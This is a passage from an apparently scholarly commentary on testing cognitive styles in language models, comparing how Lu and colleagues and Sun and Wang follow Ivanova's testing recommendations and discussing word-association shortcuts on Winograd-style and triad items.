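But the idea of a machine culture is hard to test as it stands, because Hu and colleagues infer it largely from the models' failure to match human patterns, and almost any inconsistent set of results would fit. People are also holistic on some tests and analytic on others, so inconsistency doesn't distinguish machines from humans. The evidence comes from only two companies' models, with a single standard prompt for each task. A more specific prediction could be that models from different companies resemble one another more than any of them resembles a human population.

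### Ivanova's advice

Ivanova sets aside the question of whether a machine can have mental capacities and gives 14 recommendations for testing them. The published version appeared in 2025 in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Sun and Wang say that the study by Lu and colleagues "clearly contradicts" these principles. They have a point about some of them, but their own experiments don't follow all of the advice either. The details of Lu's materials in this table come from Sun and Wang:

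| Recommendation | Lu and colleagues | Sun and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid well-known test items | Mostly used published tests | Wrote new items based on published scales |
| Make the materials available | Did not release items or prompts | Released items, prompts and data |
| Compare models with people on the same items | Used tests with earlier human results | Report no human answers to the new items |
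| Use more than one test | Seven tests | Four experiments and the circles task |
| Be careful about generalising to other models | Tested two models | Tested eight models |

Ivanova also advises researchers to look for shortcuts that could produce the expected answer. Models used such shortcuts on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of everyday knowledge. One item reads, "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too small," and asks what is too small. By 2020, models were getting over 90 percent of such questions right. When researchers then removed parts of the sentences needed to work out the answer, models still did better than chance, so some of their success had come from associations between words.

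An experimenter could run a similar check on the triads by leaving out "train" and asking the model to choose between "bus" and "tracks". If it still usually chose "tracks", its answer to the full triad might reflect a preference for that word. If the preference disappeared, the model must have been using "train". But it might still have chosen "tracks" only because "train" and "tracks" often occur together in text, without using any knowledge of how trains run. People may rely on the same kind of association, so a relational pairing isn't conclusive evidence of holistic processing in them either.
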